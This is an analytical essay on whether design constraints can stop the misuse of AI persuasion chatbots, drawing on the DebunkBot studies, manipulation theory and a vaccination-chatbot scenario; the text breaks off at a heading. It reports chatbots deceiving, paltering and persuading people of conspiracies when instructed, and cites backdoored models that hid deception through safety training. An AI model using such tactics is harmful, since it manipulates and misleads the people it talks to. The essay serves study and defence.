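# Can Design Constraints and Developer Intent Prevent the Misuse of AI Persuasion Systems?

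## What persuasion systems are and what counts as misusing them

A persuasion system is an AI system built or instructed to change people's beliefs, attitudes or actions. In experiments, chatbots of this kind have shifted opinions on vaccines, climate change and presidential candidates, and companies have begun to deploy them as sales agents. The best-known research example is DebunkBot, which three researchers at American universities built to talk people out of conspiracy theories and described in the journal *Science* in September 2024. Its purpose is benign, but anyone with access to its settings could reverse that purpose by rewriting one sentence.

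*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, reports two experiments with 2,190 Americans who each believed some conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory in their own words, gave their evidence for it and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. About 60% then had a three-round written conversation, averaging eight minutes, in which the AI argued against the theory. The rest talked with it about something harmless, such as firefighters. Everyone knew they were talking to a machine. In the first experiment, belief fell by 21% among those who got the counter-arguments and by 1% among the controls. In the second, it fell by 19% and 3%. Over a quarter of the people treated in the first experiment ended up below the midpoint of the scale. The researchers followed up with that experiment's participants after ten days and two months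 and found no measurable rebound in belief, although about three in ten had dropped out by the later date. They did not follow up the second experiment, so the evidence that the effect lasts comes from one sample of paid online survey takers.

In June 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper behind these figures, a notice that alerts readers to a problem while the journal looks into it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes two faults: the manuscript and the analysis code applied the participant screening criteria inconsistently, and the public dataset contains stray rows left by a code-merging error. The authors say that a corrected analysis gives results of the same direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The journal was still evaluating those results when it published the notice. According to Retraction Watch's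 *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the authors reported the problem themselves, and the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The exact percentages are therefore provisional, but the effect looks fairly solid.

Bittel reports in *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* that teachers now use the system in lessons on critical thinking. Uko (2026) describes in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* newer work by the same research group, in which chatbots countered conspiracy theories that were still emerging.

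### How such a system is put together

DebunkBot runs on a general-purpose language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce fitting replies to whatever someone types. It has no special component for persuasion. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, without web search or extra training, and called it over the internet from an ordinary survey page. The model can be replaced, and the public version has since moved to Google's Gemini.

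The researchers gave this model an instruction, which is text that the model receives before the conversation starts and that the participant does not write. They began it with the goal, to "very effectively persuade users to stop believing" the theory in question, then told the model to use simple language and to work from the user's own reasoning in its reply.

The software also gave the model information about the participant. It supplied the model's own one-sentence summary of the participant's theory, along with the confidence score, and passed on the participant's account of the evidence as the opening message. Costello and colleagues tailored the rebuttals because two people can believe the same theory on different grounds, and a standard rebuttal will miss the grounds that matter to at least one of them. Their design could not show how much the tailoring contributed, because no group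 received an untailored rebuttal. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on personalisation in general mixed, with some studies finding a gain of around three percentage points and others little or none.

The last component is the conversation. At each round, the software sent the model everything both sides had written so far, so the next reply could answer the latest objection. A leaflet cannot do this, and a human debater can do it only by knowing a great deal about subjects such as the melting point of steel.

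The instruction did not require the chatbot to be accurate, but the claims that were checked were almost all true. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a set of representative conversations as true, one as misleading and none as false. This accuracy is partly due to how OpenAI trained its model, and probably also to the subject, since accurate evidence against most conspiracy theories is easy to find. A few participants (1.2%) named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme, and the conversations did not measurably lower their belief in it. With so few people, the estimate is very imprecise, so it is only weak evidence about whether the truth would restrain a system with a bad goal.

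The goal is the easiest part to change. For some of the controls in their own study, the researchers instructed the same software to debate whether cats or dogs are better, and it did. They also warned that without suitable guardrails such models might lead people into unfounded beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) gave several models the opposite goal, with permission to lie, and found that most of them raised belief in conspiracy theories about as effectively as they lowered it.

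### Dual use, persuasion and manipulation

A technology is dual-use if the same ability can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The term comes from diplomacy and export control, where it covers goods with both civilian and military applications. In a persuasion system, that ability is answering, immediately and at length, whatever reason a person gives for what they think. Whether a conversation helps or harms depends on how the system argues, whether its claims are true, and what happens to the listener afterwards, so the division into civilian and military uses does not fit. Each of these three factors needs its own terms.

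Much of that vocabulary comes from El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, a paper written mostly at Google DeepMind. They use persuasion as an umbrella term for influence on belief or action that a person could, at least in theory, resist. This excludes coercion, which works through means such as threats. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. Much manipulation involves no deception, as when someone plays on a widow's loneliness to get her signature without telling her anything untrue.

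By this standard, DebunkBot mostly persuades by rational means. It used evidence-based alternative explanations extensively in 83% of its conversations, and it used emotional and social tactics far less. However, these findings rely on a language model's labels, which the researchers did not systematically check against human judgement.

El-Sayed and her co-authors also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm occurs when an influence bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning, whatever the result. Outcome harm occurs when the influence leaves someone poorer, sicker or otherwise worse off. The two often occur together, as when a chatbot convinces someone that they have no friends and the person then harms themselves. But either can occur alone. A parent persuaded by good arguments to cook a nutritious meal may serve it to a child with an allergy that neither the parent nor the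 adviser knew about, which is outcome harm without process harm. A fitness coach who shames a client into exercising may improve the client's health, but many ethicists would call the method wrong in itself, even if other considerations can sometimes outweigh the wrong.

A safeguard that filters conversations may spot a manipulative tactic, because the tactic is in the text. It is much less likely to spot a bad outcome, which depends on facts about the listener's life that nobody typed in. El-Sayed and colleagues think existing safeguards focus too much on outcomes, and they propose targeting the process of persuasion instead.

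That proposal requires distinguishing manipulation from legitimate persuasion, and researchers disagree about how to do so. One influential definition holds that manipulation is inherently covert, but some philosophers offer counterexamples, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) claims only that manipulation "often operates covertly". Researchers also disagree about emotion. The same paper treats emotional framing as a way to sway people by something other than the merits of an argument, whereas El-Sayed's group holds that relevant feelings can be part of sound reasoning. A chatbot that encourages vaccination by describing what measles does to a small child would pass the El-Sayed group's test but might fail the paper's.

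The most important disagreement here is over whether manipulation must be intentional. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately subverting honesty, transparency and human autonomy. El-Sayed's definition of manipulative output requires no such purpose and depends only on the output's likely effect on the reader. A developer who meant well could therefore have built a manipulative product under El-Sayed's definition, but not under one that requires intent. The effects-based definition is more useful for judging a safeguard, because the target suffers the same impairment whether or not anyone intended it.

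Even an agreed definition would leave hard cases. Most real attempts at persuasion mix good reasons with pressure, as the fitness coach does, so anyone counting manipulative tactics in transcripts has to decide sentence by sentence. Bengio and colleagues call the distinction contentious in practice for much the same reason. But some cases are clear. Misuse of a persuasion system means using it to manipulate or mislead people to their harm, and anyone would count a forged message from the bank as misuse.

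### Who does the misusing

A persuasion system involves four parties. The developer builds the model, the operator configures and deploys it, the user talks to it, and the target is the person whose mind or behavior it is meant to change. One party can fill several roles. In the DebunkBot study, OpenAI was the developer, the researchers were the operator, and each participant was both user and target. The good intentions that made the system benign were mainly the researchers', since OpenAI had supplied a general-purpose model that would also debate unrelated topics such as house pets.

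People usually picture the misuser as someone with no part in building or running the system. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a phishing email (a message designed to trick its reader into a harmful click) that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for a research study, using an AI-written profile of the recipient. The email praises the recipient's recent paper on phishing detection and offers a link to a research collaboration. In a real fraud of this kind, the criminal is the user, and the target never sees the chatbot.

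A paying operator has more power than that, because the operator writes the instructions. Companies now place sales agents on their websites, and there is nothing wrong with an agent that recommends a product for honest reasons. But a company misuses the agent when it instructs it to invent a shortage, or not to disclose a defect that the customer has asked about. This can happen even if neither the user nor the developer intends any harm.

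Developers can also misuse these systems themselves. Several studies that Bengio and colleagues review found that products optimised to hold users' attention, including some AI companions, can foster psychological dependence or reinforce harmful beliefs. The review classes these effects as unintended, which again raises the question of whether manipulation must be deliberate. A company that learns of the dependence and keeps optimising for it has a weaker excuse. Developers could also deceive people deliberately. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues conclude from their experiments that models would comply, and probably succeed, if their designers instructed them to deceive the public. One model they tested mostly refused, but its developer had chosen to make it do so.

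### What "prevent" could mean

A design constraint is a built-in limit on what a system argues for, how it argues, whom it addresses or who can change its settings. People who ask whether such constraints prevent misuse may use different standards.

In the strictest sense, preventing misuse means making it impossible, so that nobody, however skilled or determined, can get the system to manipulate a target. A single successful misuse would refute a claim to have done this. The claim hardly makes sense when developers misuse their own product, since whoever installed the constraint can remove it.

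A constraint can also make misuse harder or less effective, so that a fraudster needs more time or skill, or a manipulative conversation persuades fewer people and shifts their views less. Evidence for this is a matter of degree, and a fair test compares the constrained system with whatever the misuser would use instead. A refusal gives little protection if the misuser can easily get the same message from another model. Switching to another system for the same purpose is called substitution, and it can make a safeguard look more effective in a laboratory, where participants use only one chatbot, than it is in practice.

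A developer may instead accept that some misuse will happen and try to make it detectable so that someone can intervene. AI companies already investigate influence operations that run on their models. This approach requires a record to examine and someone with the power to act on it. An open-weight model has public parameters, so anyone can run and alter it, and the developer has neither the record nor the power to act once a misuser runs it on a private machine. Bengio and colleagues note that manipulation can be hard to recognise even with a full record.

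There are four main views on how far misuse can be prevented. The first is that design can favour honest use, because the right training and rules can make a system good at arguing for what is true and poor at arguing for what is false. The second, and the main rival to the first, is that persuasive ability serves whoever controls the system, so a constraint lasts only as long as the controller wants it to. The third is that control should come from limiting who may run a persuasion system and for what purposes, for instance by restricting it to vetted users. The fourth is that the harm is limited whatever the builders do, because people are hard to persuade and getting a message to them often costs more than producing it.

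## The case that good design can keep persuasion honest

The idea that people who build persuasive machines have duties of their own is older than chatbots. In 1999 Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander set out eight principles for persuasive technology, meaning products whose main purpose is to change what their users think or do. Their examples included slot machines and a crying doll meant to discourage teenage parenthood. They argued that a slot machine can't sensibly be blamed when a gambler loses his savings, because it forms no intentions. They blamed the people who made and bought the machine, and also the gambler, who still chose to play.

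Under one standard, designers are responsible for the outcomes they intend and for any unintended ones they could reasonably have predicted. If a campaign for eating more fruit kills someone with a kumquat allergy, the campaigner is not at fault, because the allergy is rare, but would be if it were common. This standard is demanding for a system like DebunkBot. Its builders could see how little work it would take to reverse its goal, so a reversal is predictable, and their good intentions do not excuse them from planning for it.

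The principles also forbid misinforming people for their own good, as a bathroom scale would if it showed a teenage girl a lower weight to protect her from an eating disorder. Designers should disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, except where disclosure would seriously undermine an ethical goal. The last principle is a golden rule that designers should never try to persuade anyone of something they would not agree to be persuaded of themselves. To apply it, a designer imagines not knowing whether they will be the persuader or the target.

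A dishonest designer can ignore all eight principles. Today's supporters of design constraints want to go further and build such duties into the system, where they would constrain people who do not accept them.

### Methods that work better for the side that is right

The main argument that good design can keep persuasion honest comes from Scott Alexander's essay on political debate, *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017). Alexander was answering commentators who thought that facts do not change minds and that the truth needs better stories and documentaries. He pointed out that a tobacco company can hire a good documentary-maker too. He called film, rhetoric and violence symmetric weapons because they work equally well for every side, so whoever wins with them wins by coincidence. Logical debate is asymmetric, he argued, because the side that is right can usually produce stronger evidence.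 A reader commenting on the essay extended the distinction to tools, asking whether a technique helps people more when what they are doing is a good idea.

Constraints on a persuasion system should hinder dishonest users much more than honest ones. Suppose a truthful campaign and a lying one each move people by 12 points on some scale. A rule that halves everyone's effect leaves both at 6, which reduces the harm and the benefit equally and gives the truthful campaign no advantage. Supporters of design want a rule that takes, say, 1 point from the truthful campaign and 8 from the lying one.

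There is decent evidence that honest persuaders can accept strict limits and remain about as effective. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested versions of the DebunkBot conversation on 1,290 Americans, changing one element at a time. The standard version lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 10.9 points out of 100. Belief fell by 11.6 points when the researchers told the model to inform people instead of persuading them, and by 9.1 when they warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds. The only change that made a large difference was requiring the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, which reduced the effect to 3.8 points. A debunker who relies on facts alone therefore seems to lose little persuasive power. However, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half of the full effect,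 so it could have missed a moderate loss.

The other half of the argument is that dishonest persuaders lose much more, and the evidence for this is mixed. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that an instruction to be accurate made chatbots less persuasive when they promoted conspiracy theories. Some of the persuasive effect remained because the model could palter, or mislead people with statements that are each true.

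Alexander expected truth to have an advantage under ideal conditions, which he said might never occur in real life. One condition was that both parties enter a debate prepared to change their minds. A chatbot with a fixed goal cannot meet that condition, and it can usually draw on far more information than its listener. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied such exchanges in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model, that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Advisers arguing for the right answer were more persuasive only when participants had been very confident in their first answer. When participants were not told whether their final answers were right, a model that was always wrong persuaded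 them in 48% of cases, compared with 38% for a model that was always right.

Jones and colleagues picked these puzzles because people find them hard. In a trial run, students choosing between two options got only 47% right, so most participants had little knowledge to test an argument against. The same is true of many people who ask a chatbot about a medicine or a pension. The result weakens the hope that people will reach the truth unaided. Supporters of design can fairly reply that this is why they want constraints, which require the system to provide the check that the listener cannot.

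### The features and whom they bind

The table sets out the main features a designer can use. Each limits some misusers and leaves others free.

| Feature | How it should work | Misuser it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal or topic | The system argues for one stated aim and declines the rest | Users who want to turn it to another purpose; operators too, if the developer holds the lock |
| Truth constraint | The system may persuade only with accurate claims | Anyone whose case depends on invented facts |
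| Traceable sources | Each factual claim leads to a document the target can open | Anyone who fabricates evidence, provided that someone checks |
| Disclosure | The target learns that the speaker is an AI, who runs it and what it is trying to achieve | Operators who need to pass as a friend or a neutral adviser |
| Limits on personal data and targeting | The system receives no profile of the target's habits, health or debts | Operators and fraudsters who fit the pitch to a weakness |
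| Goals set by the target | The target chooses what the system should help them do, and can change it | Operators whose aims the target does not share |
| Limits on contact with vulnerable people | The system turns away children and hands people in crisis to a human | Operators who profit from dependence or distress |
| Settings on the developer's servers | Operators and users send requests but cannot alter the model or its fixed rules | Operators and users, but not the developer |
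| Logging | The developer keeps a record of instructions and conversations | Anyone the developer can identify and cut off |

Restricting a chatbot to one topic is not enough to prevent misuse. A chatbot that may talk only about vaccines can still argue against them, so the restriction must also cover the position it takes.

Requiring traceable sources leaves a similar gap. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, which competes in the American school sport of policy debate. Every substantive claim it makes must trace back to an item in a database of more than three million pieces of evidence. Five experienced debate coaches scored its summaries at 4.81 out of 5 for faithfulness to the evidence, compared with 4.05 for summaries by humans. But DeepDebater argues whichever side it is given. In 20 simulated debates against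 human-written cases, judged by another AI, it won eight of ten when proposing a policy and nine of ten when opposing one. The sourcing requirement kept it close to the documents, but on contested policies there are documents supporting both sides. Sourcing should do more to restrain a system arguing for a claim with almost no real evidence, such as a flat earth.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required a limited form of disclosure since 2 August 2026. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this kind of disclosure on 1,500 British adults, who each talked with a chatbot arguing for one of 60 policies. The chatbot moved attitudes by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. Almost everyone recognised it as an AI even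 without the label. A third group saw the same label plus a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the stance it would argue for and an order to conceal its goal. In that group, attitudes moved by 6.3 points.

So disclosing a chatbot's purpose does have an effect, but the experiment does not show that the effect is greatest for dishonest persuaders, because every participant faced the same chatbot. There is some reason to think it is, since the card revealed an order to conceal, which an honest operator would not have given. The warning in *Just the Facts* did not mention concealment and made no detectable difference. But the topics also differed, and people may guard their political opinions more closely than their views on the moon landing.

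Disclosure also depends on the operator's honesty. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that operators can misrepresent a chatbot's purpose, and they want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They suggest borrowing from EU rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor and explain how they selected the audience. Their result also exposes a weakness in Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's exception for ethical goals. A campaign that would lose half its effect through disclosure could claim the exception, since nearly every campaigner believes their goal is ethical.

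Limits on personal data address the older commercial practice of profiling people. *The Peril of Persuasion in the Big Tech Age* describes how companies combine browsing and search histories with offline purchases, places visited and insurance policies, then use the resulting profiles to provoke a specific response. Such a profile would be very useful to a fraudster, but an honest persuader also needs to know something about the listener. DebunkBot worked from each participant's own reasons, and El-Sayed and colleagues regard fitting a sound argument to someone's concerns as part of rational persuasion. A sensible limit would let the system use what the listener chooses to tell it, but not what the operator bought or inferred.

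Letting the target set the goal goes further, because it removes the operator's aim from the conversation. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025), a study of chatbots that play a person's future self, recommends showing several possible futures by default and telling users when they are seeing only one. Letting the target set the goal suits someone who is trying to choose a career or quit smoking. It is less useful against conspiracy theories, because few people who believe one ask a chatbot to change their mind. A target can also choose a harmful goal. El-Sayed and colleagues note that encouragement to count calories helps one person but harms another who is already underweight.

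That danger is one reason for limiting contact with vulnerable people. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) offers a design code that requires social chatbots to be consistent about not being human and forbids them to manufacture intimacy or isolate users from other people. An evaluator can check some of these rules by reading a single reply, but others, such as avoiding excessive notifications or supporting time limits, concern the whole product. Rules specific to children or people in distress also need a way to recognise them, which may require data that is unavailable under a privacy limit.

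Settings and logs kept on a server protect the other features from tampering, though they don't make an argument honest. That protection ends once someone misusing the system has a private copy of the model or switches to a different one.

### Mitigations for particular tactics

El-Sayed and colleagues group persuasion tactics into six mechanisms and rank them by their risk of damaging a person's reasoning, so that developers know where to begin. Deception ranks highest, along with manipulative strategies such as fearmongering and gaslighting (making someone doubt their own sense of reality). The middle three are anthropomorphism (leading people to treat the machine as human), building trust and rapport, and changing how a choice is presented, including by selectively omitting facts. Personalisation ranks last. Most of the researchers' remedies apply to several mechanisms, so they do not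 prescribe one for each.

The easiest remedy is an instruction telling the model which tactics to avoid. This approach has been called fragile and unpredictable, and an operator who writes the instructions can also delete them. A classifier, which is a model that reads text and labels it, is more reliable. Developers can use one to block manipulative replies or to penalise them during training. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has built classifiers for fearmongering, scapegoating and setting groups against each other. These tactics show in the wording, but selective omission is harder to catch because a classifier would need information about what the reply left out.

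Developers can also train the model on human ratings, rewarding honest replies and penalising manipulative ones. This works badly against manipulation that relies on trust and rapport, because raters may not notice the manipulation or may like the reply because of it. Flattery is an obvious example, and it was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion in the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest giving raters AI assistants that point out what they have missed. They also discuss inspecting a model's internal computations for signs of deception, which would avoid relying on people who might be deceived, but in 2024 they judged the existing methods for doing this to have serious limitations.

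They propose testing how well a model persuades real people, for example by having it try to get volunteers to download a harmless fake virus. Testers can also try to provoke specific tactics, such as gaslighting, and give the results to the people who train the classifiers.

### Keeping knowledge of human weakness out of training

All of these measures act on a model already trained on text about how to manipulate people. In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* (2025), Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State Dickinson Law, proposes that legislators ban research in behavioural economics and neuroscience from training data. The ban would cover work on loss aversion (people's tendency to feel losses more than equal gains), anchoring (the influence of the first number they hear) and the effects of time pressure and reward. He calls such exclusions "datarails", by analogy with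 the guardrails that limit a model's output.

His main argument is that inputs are easier to control than outputs, because a developer can review a dataset before training starts, while filtering outputs requires anticipating every trick that users will invent. He would enforce the ban through documentation, inspection of random samples of the data, and bounties for hackers who get a model to reveal forbidden material. Specialised systems for medicine and education could be exempt, with the educational ones isolated from other AI programs and the internet.

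If the ban worked, it would constrain both operators and users, since neither could draw on knowledge the model never acquired. Skladany concedes that a model might learn the same weaknesses from the way people talk to each other. That seems a serious problem, because novels, sales letters and sermons are full of techniques that psychologists named but did not invent. Another problem is that most of the chatbot's effect in *Just the Facts* came from evidence and argument, which the ban would not restrict, so a system could still mislead people with false or selective evidence. The ban would also hinder honest uses, such as a chatbot that teaches pensioners to recognise high-pressure selling, which requires information about how such selling works. Skladany makes a policy argument and offers no experiment showing that a model trained this way manipulates people less.

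### A vaccination chatbot in honest and hostile hands

Suppose a regional health authority runs a chatbot for parents who are unsure about the measles vaccine, using a model hosted by a commercial developer. The chatbot argues for vaccination and declines to discuss other subjects. It makes only accurate claims and links each one to a published study. A banner says that the chatbot is an AI, that the health authority runs it, and that the authority wants children vaccinated. The chatbot has no information about parents except what they type, and it begins by asking what they want to know. It turns children away and passes distressed parents to a nurse. The developer keeps the logs.

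An honest authority gives up very little under these constraints. It doesn't need to make false claims, and parents worried about side effects will say so without being profiled. The banner disclosing the system's purpose may make some parents more resistant, but probably fewer than if they discovered that purpose later.

Then a new director takes over who opposes vaccination. The effect depends on who controls each setting. If all the rules are in the instructions that the authority writes, the director's staff can quickly delete them, leaving only the habits that the developer trained into the model. If the developer has locked the goal, the staff cannot turn the chatbot against the vaccine and can do no worse than shut it down. But a company that sells a general-purpose model to many customers is unlikely to write each customer's goals, so more plausibly the authority chooses the goal,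 the library of studies and the wording about the chatbot's purpose, while the developer enforces accuracy, the AI label, the ban on outside data, the rules on vulnerable people and the logging.

Under that division, the staff instruct the chatbot to discourage vaccination. The truth constraint stops it from claiming that the vaccine causes autism, but it can still tell parents, truthfully, that the vaccine occasionally causes a seizure brought on by fever, while leaving out that measles causes such seizures more often. The chatbot links the claim to a genuine study from a library that the staff have cut down to studies of side effects. The opening question now helps the director, because a parent who asks about risks gets a list of them.

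The AI label stays up and has about as much effect as it had on the British participants. In the line about purpose, the authority now says it wants parents to make an informed choice. The data rule keeps purchased profiles away from the model, but the authority already holds patient records and can send the link first to families whose older child once had a seizure. Children still cannot use the chatbot, and distressed parents still reach a nurse, but the nurse now works for the new director.

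The changed instruction is in the logs from the first day, but someone at the developer has to read it, recognise the campaign as misuse even though its statements are true, and be willing to cut off a public health authority. Even if the developer closes the account, the authority can move the chatbot to an open-weight model.

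## The case that persuasive ability serves whoever controls it

The new director in that example only had to change what the chatbot argued for, not make it more persuasive. People who distrust design constraints think most persuasion systems can be redirected in this way, and they give several independent arguments for that view.

### One skill for every conclusion

The broadest argument is that persuasion takes the same skill whether the conclusion is true or false. A speaker has to find the considerations that will move a particular listener, and a system that can do this for one conclusion can do it for others. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) quotes Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk, who imagined a system that would let people enter any conclusion and a target audience and get back the most convincing arguments. DeepDebater, which won most of its simulated debates whichever side it argued,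 is already a rough version of this.

*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) expresses the search for persuasive facts mathematically. Suppose a defence lawyer has a file of true facts and may reveal any selection of them to a juror, who will acquit once she is at least 90% confident that the defendant is innocent. The lawyer needs a selection R for which π(E | R) ≥ p, where E is the claim that the defendant is innocent, π(E | R) is the juror's confidence in E after learning R, and p is the threshold, here 0.9.

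The lawyer can easily work out how confident a given selection of facts would make the juror, but finding a good selection can be very hard because each fact changes what the others mean. A petrol receipt supports an alibi until the juror learns that the petrol station is next door to the crime scene. The lawyer therefore can't score the facts one at a time and keep the best, and a file of 50 facts allows more than a quadrillion selections.

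Wojtowicz proved that this problem is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but nobody knows how to solve any of these problems quickly in every case, and a quick method for one would solve them all. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Nobody has proved it, but Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his own confidence at 96%.

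The published proof contains a mistake. It converts another puzzle from the family into a persuasion problem, but in that problem extra facts can never hurt the speaker, so the speaker can reveal everything without searching. The theorem still holds, because a different puzzle (set cover) converts into a case where each fact removes some of the listener's doubts but also some of her reasons to believe.

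The formula works for any claim E, true or false. The same search can build a case for "this vaccine is safe" or "this vaccine is dangerous" using only true facts. The theorem also helps explain why people can be persuaded even when all the information is public. They could in principle assemble the argument themselves, but accepting someone else's is much easier. Wojtowicz expects systems capable of explanation and creativity to be powerful tools for manipulation too, much as a model built to avoid toxic drugs can be inverted to look for poisons.

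However, the theorem concerns the hardest cases, and Wojtowicz points out that cherry-picking is often easy. Someone who wants to exaggerate an average can report only the highest measurements. The theorem also doesn't show that false claims are as easy to argue for as true ones. For some false claims, no selection of true facts will get the listener past the threshold, and supporters of design constraints hope to exploit this kind of asymmetry.

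But in this model, a machine that makes the search easier seems to help people most when the full evidence is against them. A lawyer whose whole file supports her client can give it to the juror, if he has time to read it, but one whose file points to guilt must find a misleading selection, so she benefits more from help with the search. In a real trial, though, the prosecutor would reveal what she left out. Kokotajlo likewise expects defences against persuasion tools to improve along with the tools, so that public reasoning gets worse, but not drastically.

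### Training a model to explain and training it to persuade

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes argues that training a model to explain things correctly is much harder than training it to persuade. This makes it harder for a developer to avoid these problems by training a model only to explain. To train for persuasion, a company can pay people to chat with the model and ask them afterwards what they believe. Barnes calculated that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. To train for correct explanation, the company needs experts in each subject to check the explanations.

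Developers are tempted to use customer ratings, which are easy to collect, to judge both whether an explanation is convincing and whether it is correct. Customers usually can't tell a correct explanation from one that only sounds correct, so a model trained on their ratings learns to sound correct. Barnes thinks that training on unfiltered customer feedback will tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear, even if nobody set out to build a persuasion system. A reader of her essay added that the gap between measuring persuasiveness and measuring correctness is widest in philosophy, where people can easily report being convinced but hardly anyone agrees on what makes an explanation correct. Much the same could be said of moral and political questions, where persuasion matters a great deal.

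Persuasion systems built for good causes also serve whoever controls them. Barnes imagines technology companies that respond to public pressure by attaching automatic replies to misleading posts, then tune the replies according to how well they work. The companies would in effect be training a system to persuade people of beliefs chosen by experts and authorities. Anyone who later took over that choice would have a system already tuned to persuade. The DebunkBot researchers measured success by how far belief fell, which is sensible in an experiment, but using that measure as a training signal would reward a convincing falsehood as much as a convincing fact.

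*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026) also finds it plausible that AI will become far more persuasive than people without becoming reliably truthful. The paper argues that if convincing arguments for false conclusions become common, finding an argument convincing is no longer much of a reason to accept its conclusion. Honest persuaders would also suffer, since their listeners would have less reason to trust a good argument.

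Barnes treats the gap as a practical difficulty that developers can reduce. She wants them to measure truthfulness, stop training on unfiltered feedback and prohibit persuasive uses of their products. She also doubts that the easily collected signal is as good as it looks, because what people say just after a conversation may not match what they believe or act on a month later. The fact-checker found almost no false claims in DebunkBot's conversations, so developers have clearly had some success with accuracy. But this accuracy comes from training, and someone with access to the model can change it with further training.

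### Whoever holds the system can change its constraints

Every constraint is implemented as text, as a separate filter or in the model's parameters, and whoever controls that part of the system can change it. Someone with that control may eventually want to. This argument from reversibility does not depend on how persuasive the system is.

The constraints that are easiest to install are also the easiest to remove. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper on the misuse of alignment methods (techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend), compares what it takes to change different kinds of constraint. An operator can rewrite an instruction at once, with almost no money or skill. Changing what a model learned in post-training requires access to its parameters, along with moderate to high computing power and expertise. Filtering the original training data has the deepest effect,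 but redoing it means training the model again from scratch, which only very well-funded organisations can afford.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how quickly an owner can change what a model says. Ball and Hackemann recount that Musk publicly promised to fix answers he disagreed with, and that the model's tone soon shifted, apparently because its instructions had changed. One new instruction was to be more "politically incorrect", and Grok went on to praise Hitler. The instructions were easy to rewrite, but the side effects were hard to control and conspicuous enough to make the news. A more careful owner might have shifted the model's opinions without anyone noticing.

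Supporters of design constraints can reply that a constraint one party can change may still bind everyone else. A fraudster who uses a hosted chatbot, for example, is bound by the developer's fixed rules. The argument therefore applies most strongly to developers, operators who write their own rules, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model, who can remove its refusals or train it to be more persuasive.

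Another possible reply is that developers might be able to make honesty hard to remove, since training can leave lasting traits. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) describes an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues that gives this idea some support. Hubinger's team trained models to behave deceptively when a particular trigger appeared, then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. The behaviour survived, and one method taught the models to hide it better. This shows that a trained trait can persist, although the experiment tested deception rather than honesty. Ball and Hackemann, however, describe the effects of post-training as fairly shallow and note that further training can remove them.

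### The designer's purpose does not fix the use

Thomas Edison promoted the phonograph largely as a machine for taking dictation, but the public wanted it for music. Ihde (2008), in *The Designer Fallacy and Technological Imagination*, uses the term "designer fallacy" for the belief that a designer's intention settles what a technology is. He borrowed the idea from literary criticism, where most critics no longer think that a text means whatever its author intended. Ihde emphasizes unintended uses, the material's possibilities and limits, and the culture in which people take up the technology, and he rejects the simple picture in which a designer shapes a pliable material towards a final use. He calls technologies "multistable", meaning that the same object can have several stable uses.

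Applied to persuasion systems, the argument is that the people who use a product receive its features but not its designer's intentions. DebunkBot's components suit a campaign against vaccines about as well as one against conspiracy theories.

Other philosophers of technology hold that artefacts carry values and make some uses easier than others. Langdon Winner's 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* is the classic statement of this view. One of his examples is a mechanical tomato harvester that favoured large growers because small farms could not afford it, though nobody designed it to drive small growers out of business. By this reasoning, a chatbot that must link each claim to a source is harder to use for deception, and one that keeps a file on lonely customers is easier to use for fraud, whatever its designers intended.

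These views are closer than they look. Ihde thinks material constraints help shape how an object is used, so he does not claim that an object can serve every purpose. According to the philosopher Rosenberger, Ihde also held that designers should do their best to forecast how a technology will develop, even though multistable technologies are unpredictable. The remaining dispute is over how strongly a given design favours good uses and how easily a misuser can remove the feature that does so. A small farmer can't easily rebuild a tomato harvester, but a chatbot's purpose often depends on a few lines of text, so Ihde's warning applies more to chatbots than to most machines.

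### Who decides what counts as accurate

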